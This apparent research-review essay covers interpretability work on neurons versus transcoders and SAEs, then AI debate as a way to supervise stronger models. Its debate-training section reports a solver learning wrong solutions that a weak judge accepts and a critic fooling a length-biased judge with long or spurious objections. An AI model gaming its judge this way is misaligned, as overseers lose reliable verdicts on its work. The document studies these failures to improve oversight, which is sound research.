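The copies also seemed to account for most of a transcoder's usefulness. The researchers measured how closely small changes in a transcoder's output followed those of the real MLP, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while all its other latents together scored about 0.05. Removing the neuron features' contributions lowered a Llama model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

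This may also explain part of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. In transcoders with 32,000 latents, about 9,800 latents reappeared with a second seed, and 78% of those were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, not many more than the 20,480 neuron poles in that layer. Slightly under half of those were neuron features, so the largest dictionaries find some stable structure that isn't a copy of a neuron.

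Transcoders were still better in some respects. They reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, although the language model's predictions stayed closer to the original when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the MLP's strongest neurons and trained a small correction. Transcoders were also much better at very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder latent that best predicted the phrase was also most active on that phrase 76% of the time. This almost never happened for neurons, despite their average AUROC of 0.988 on the same phrases. A high probing score therefore does not show that a neuron represents the concept. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and transcoder latents combined a few neurons into a clean representation of "red".

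The comparison focused on strong activations, where neurons look most interpretable. When the researchers included weaker activations, neurons became noticeably harder to interpret than transcoder latents.

It also provides little evidence about SAEs trained on the residual stream, including the ones DeepMind tested on harmful requests. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that MLP neurons have superposition but expects to find it in the residual stream, partly because the residual stream needs much more compression. In the largest Gemma 3 model, more than a million neurons write to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If she is right, researchers returning to neurons no longer have the original reason for building dictionaries of MLP activations, but they still have a reason to use SAEs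 elsewhere in the model.

### Whether leaving neurons was a mistake

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, re-examines three objections that had led researchers away from neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

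Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made "John" more likely, but an automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

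As with the SAE latents that Arad and colleagues studied, anyone who judged neurons by their inputs alone was likely to underrate them.

Moving away from single neurons was still a reasonable decision in 2023. Two separate projects had found hardly any interpretable neurons, superposition explained why, and SAEs offered a way around the problem. The automatic descriptions of neurons available then came from much weaker language models than today's. In 2022 Anthropic researchers had found that a change in a model's design made more neurons interpretable, which suggested the problem was partly fixable. But they also suspected that the change hid other features, so the result was not a strong reason to keep studying single neurons.

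But researchers should have been less confident about the explanation. One of the main examples was a single circuit, and the researchers who found it could have checked at the time whether any later neuron read the combination. If they had found none, the field might have treated superposition as one possibility among several and kept more people working on neurons. The field deprioritized neurons but didn't drop them. Some researchers kept studying them, and in November 2025 the research group Transluce showed that circuits made of neurons could be both sparse and faithful to the model.

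It is hard to tell how much of the recovery comes from better tools and how much from newer models. For InceptionV1, both seem to matter. The original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, but when he followed the messiest neurons through training, he found that they had spread into related concepts. For language models, researchers could use today's agents to examine neurons in the 2023 models. If most turned out to be interpretable, the problem was the earlier tools.

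The return to neurons also provides a new baseline for SAEs. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but worse than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The case for SAEs is strongest where no labels are available, but neurons need neither labels nor training. A direct comparison on discovery tasks would show whether SAEs are worth training for that purpose.

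### The first tests of debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge picks a winner. Each debater can point out flaws in the other's argument, and the debate can narrow until the judge only has to check a simple claim. The hope is that the honest debater will win because a false answer has flaws that an opponent can expose.

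The first large tests of debate with people used human writers in place of AI. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to each question about a story of around 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw short quotations chosen to support each answer, and some saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further, and workers did best with the quotations alone.

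In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, because a real debate has replies. They also selected better judges and gave them five minutes. Judges who saw the quotations without any arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The differences were not statistically significant.

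After the first study, Parrish and colleagues wrote that the result was not strong evidence against debate in general, and after the second they said that debate might still help with highly technical questions. A judge with a few minutes and the full text can look for the answer directly, so these studies were a poor test of debate about things a judge cannot check.

### Arguments that are too hard to refute

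A more serious problem was that the 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what can go wrong when that power is limited, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 50 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the claim is false but has to guess where the error is. If he may challenge only one step, he picks a sound one 98% of the time, and Alice wins even though the judge makes no mistake.

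Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain when a change of rules can solve this. In their example, people will believe a claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick at random from the papers she counts as support, and his chance of picking a false one is at least

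(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If she is wrong about even one of them, she loses the majority, so Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can show this. So she has to find an argument that would survive a few mistakes.

Otherwise Bob picks a part of her argument, Alice breaks that part down in the same way, and they continue until a person can judge a single small claim. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part each time, he has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie after three rounds. Repeating the process about 290 times would give a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every small claim could mean judging 99³ of them, or nearly a million.

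Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, had already dealt with obfuscated arguments for the same class of problems. One debater breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. But its guarantee held only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. In the new protocol, Bob has one strategy that works on every question against anything Alice does, which should make training more stable.

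Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. An argument with 50 essential steps is still hard to check, because Bob has only a one-in-fifty chance of finding the error. The earlier rules were therefore at fault only for arguments that can survive small mistakes. Very sensitive arguments remain a problem for the method itself, unless researchers can assume something more about how people judge.

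### When debate helps a judge

Results for debate improved when experiments hid the source text from the judge. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate between skilled people helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them further. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, not from better checking.

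Elasky and colleagues therefore gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed answer. A stronger model wrote the answer and defended it, and a critic, which was another copy of that model, could agree or disagree. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table gives the change when they added the critic to consultancy:

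| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but researchers can test for both conditions before they rely on debate. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

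People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever had an established market. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

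The human result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so the data don't support that claim. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

### Training with debate

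These experiments used debate to help a judge who was choosing between answers or checking one. The original plan was to train AI systems with debate, which is harder because a model in training can learn to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate training on mathematics problems, using the known answers only to measure progress.

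A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. In the baseline, the solver trained on the judge's verdicts alone. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

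With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the known answers. The gain at the peak is small, but stability matters more because, without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate did this only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. In 2026, another group working with a weaker model found that training raised accuracy, but the critic also learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

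### Whether anyone abandoned debate

There is little sign that the field ever abandoned debate. Papers on it appeared throughout 2022 to 2026, and DeepMind researchers contributed to both the new theory and the training experiment. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-wrote the announcement deprioritizing SAEs, also worked on the training experiment. In a public discussion in August 2026, Irving said that he had worked at several AI companies and at the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Despite changing employers, he was still discussing how to supervise systems more capable than people.

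Researchers mostly responded to debate's failures by narrowing the claim and changing the rules, which suited the evidence. The reading studies had tested short exchanges between human writers on one kind of question. The obfuscated-arguments problem showed that nobody should rely on the 2018 protocol as it stood, but not that every protocol would fail. Debate may still have lost staff at some laboratories, but publications can't show how many people worked on it each year.

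The two methods recovered for different reasons. Researchers studied single neurons again with better tools, often in newer models. They changed the debate method by giving the judge a critic with a real advantage, penalizing arguments that were too sensitive, and limiting how much the critic could write. A team that had left neurons could have learned of the change by repeating its old measurements every year or two, but a debate team would have learned very little by repeating the 2022 reading studies unchanged, because human writers had not become better at arguing.

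The recent debate experiments by Carro and colleagues also used AI debaters, a longer exchange, unfamiliar topics and judges with no text to consult, all at once, so they can't show which change made the difference. Someone could repeat the two-turn reading study with current AI debaters and change nothing else. If the arguments still didn't help, the early result would hold for reading comprehension, and the later gains would come mainly from choosing questions that judges cannot look up.
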